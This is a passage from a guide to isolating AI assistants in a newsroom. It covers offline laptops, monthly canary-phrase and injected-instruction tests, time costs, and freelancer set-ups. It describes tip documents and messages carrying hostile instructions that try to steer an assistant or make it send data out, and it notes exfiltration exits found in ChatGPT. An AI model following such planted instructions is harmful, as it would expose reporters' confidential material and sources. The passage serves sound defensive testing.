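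If the tip has an attachment, the reporter carries it to the offline laptop on a USB stick. The document might mislead the model there, but the model can't send anything out. Ordinary malware is a bigger danger because it could damage the files or copy them onto the stick. The desk should use that stick only for carrying files in, and wipe it after each trip.

None of this protects the reporter from a convincing lie. The planning dispute may be invented, so the reporter still has to check it like any other tip.

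### A test that staff can run

The desk can test most of these boundaries without writing an attack. A staff member invents a harmless phrase, such as "copper lantern 47", and puts it in a message in a reporter's main mailbox, a file on the offline laptop and an unpublished draft on the newspaper's website. They then openly ask the assistant on the research laptop to find the phrase. In separate requests, they ask it to email a colleague and to open the newspaper's publishing system. They repeat these requests in the publishing area.

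Every test request should fail because the assistant lacks the access. A refusal doesn't count as a pass, because a hostile instruction might change the model's answer. A request for approval doesn't count either, because somebody might click "allow". If the assistant can do something when its user asks, the desk should assume an attacker could make it do the same.

The tips area needs a slightly different test, in which a colleague sends the mailbox a message asking for the word "marigold" in place of a label. The program should reject that word and mark the message for a person to read.

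These tests take perhaps 20 minutes. The desk should repeat them every month and after any major update, since a company may have added a new tool or changed a default. The tests can't reveal exits that nobody knows about yet, such as those in ChatGPT before Check Point found them.

### The cost in time

Preparing the two extra laptops might take two working days, and a developer might need a week to write the program for sorting tips. Moving between areas, retyping questions and carrying files could then take each reporter half an hour a day. These are rough guesses, and a desk should measure its own times for a few weeks before deciding which parts of the set-up to keep.

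Local transcription would recover some of that time. Shelton used to spend four hours transcribing a one-hour interview by hand. If checking a machine's transcript takes an hour, a reporter with one such interview a week saves three hours. On these figures, a desk that previously used no AI would save slightly more time than it lost, while a desk that already had a cloud assistant connected to everything would lose about two and a half hours per reporter each week.

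The program for sorting tips is the easiest part to give up. At two minutes each, a reporter can read a morning's twelve tips in 24 minutes. A developer's 40-hour week equals 100 mornings of that reading, and the reporter still has to read the tips after the program has labelled them. The program would make sense for a desk that receives hundreds of messages a day, but a smaller desk would do better to read the messages directly.

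Staff may also find the arrangement so inconvenient that they use personal accounts instead, as Báez has seen. The best protection is to make the research laptop pleasant to use and to have the local transcription program working before anyone needs it. A desk that covers mostly public meetings may need only the research and publishing areas.

### A freelancer with one laptop

If a freelancer's only laptop holds highly sensitive material, using an agent on it would break the Freedom of the Press Foundation's rule, so the safest choice is to do without an agent.

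A freelancer who accepts somewhat more risk can run Cowork from Anthropic's website, in a separate browser profile, without installing the desktop app or the Chrome extension. Cowork then uses the files and connectors saved to the Claude account, not the files on the laptop. The account should have no connectors, and memory should be off. This follows the purpose of the foundation's rule more closely than its wording. Claude can still search the web and fetch pages, but it can't operate websites, so some scraping jobs won't work.

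The freelancer can keep confidential documents on an encrypted external drive. They plug it in only when the laptop is offline, use a local model to transcribe or summarise the files, and unplug it before going back online. This is less secure than using a laptop that never goes online, because a program could keep a copy of the text and send it later. The freelancer can read tips without AI and send finished articles to editors manually.

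Clients may impose stricter rules. In May 2026, the New York Times reminded freelancers not to submit material that contains AI-generated or AI-modified content or "that has been input into these tools", according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*. Staff have separate guidelines and approved tools. The quoted wording makes no exception for a model that runs offline, so a freelancer should ask the editor before using one to transcribe an interview or check a draft.
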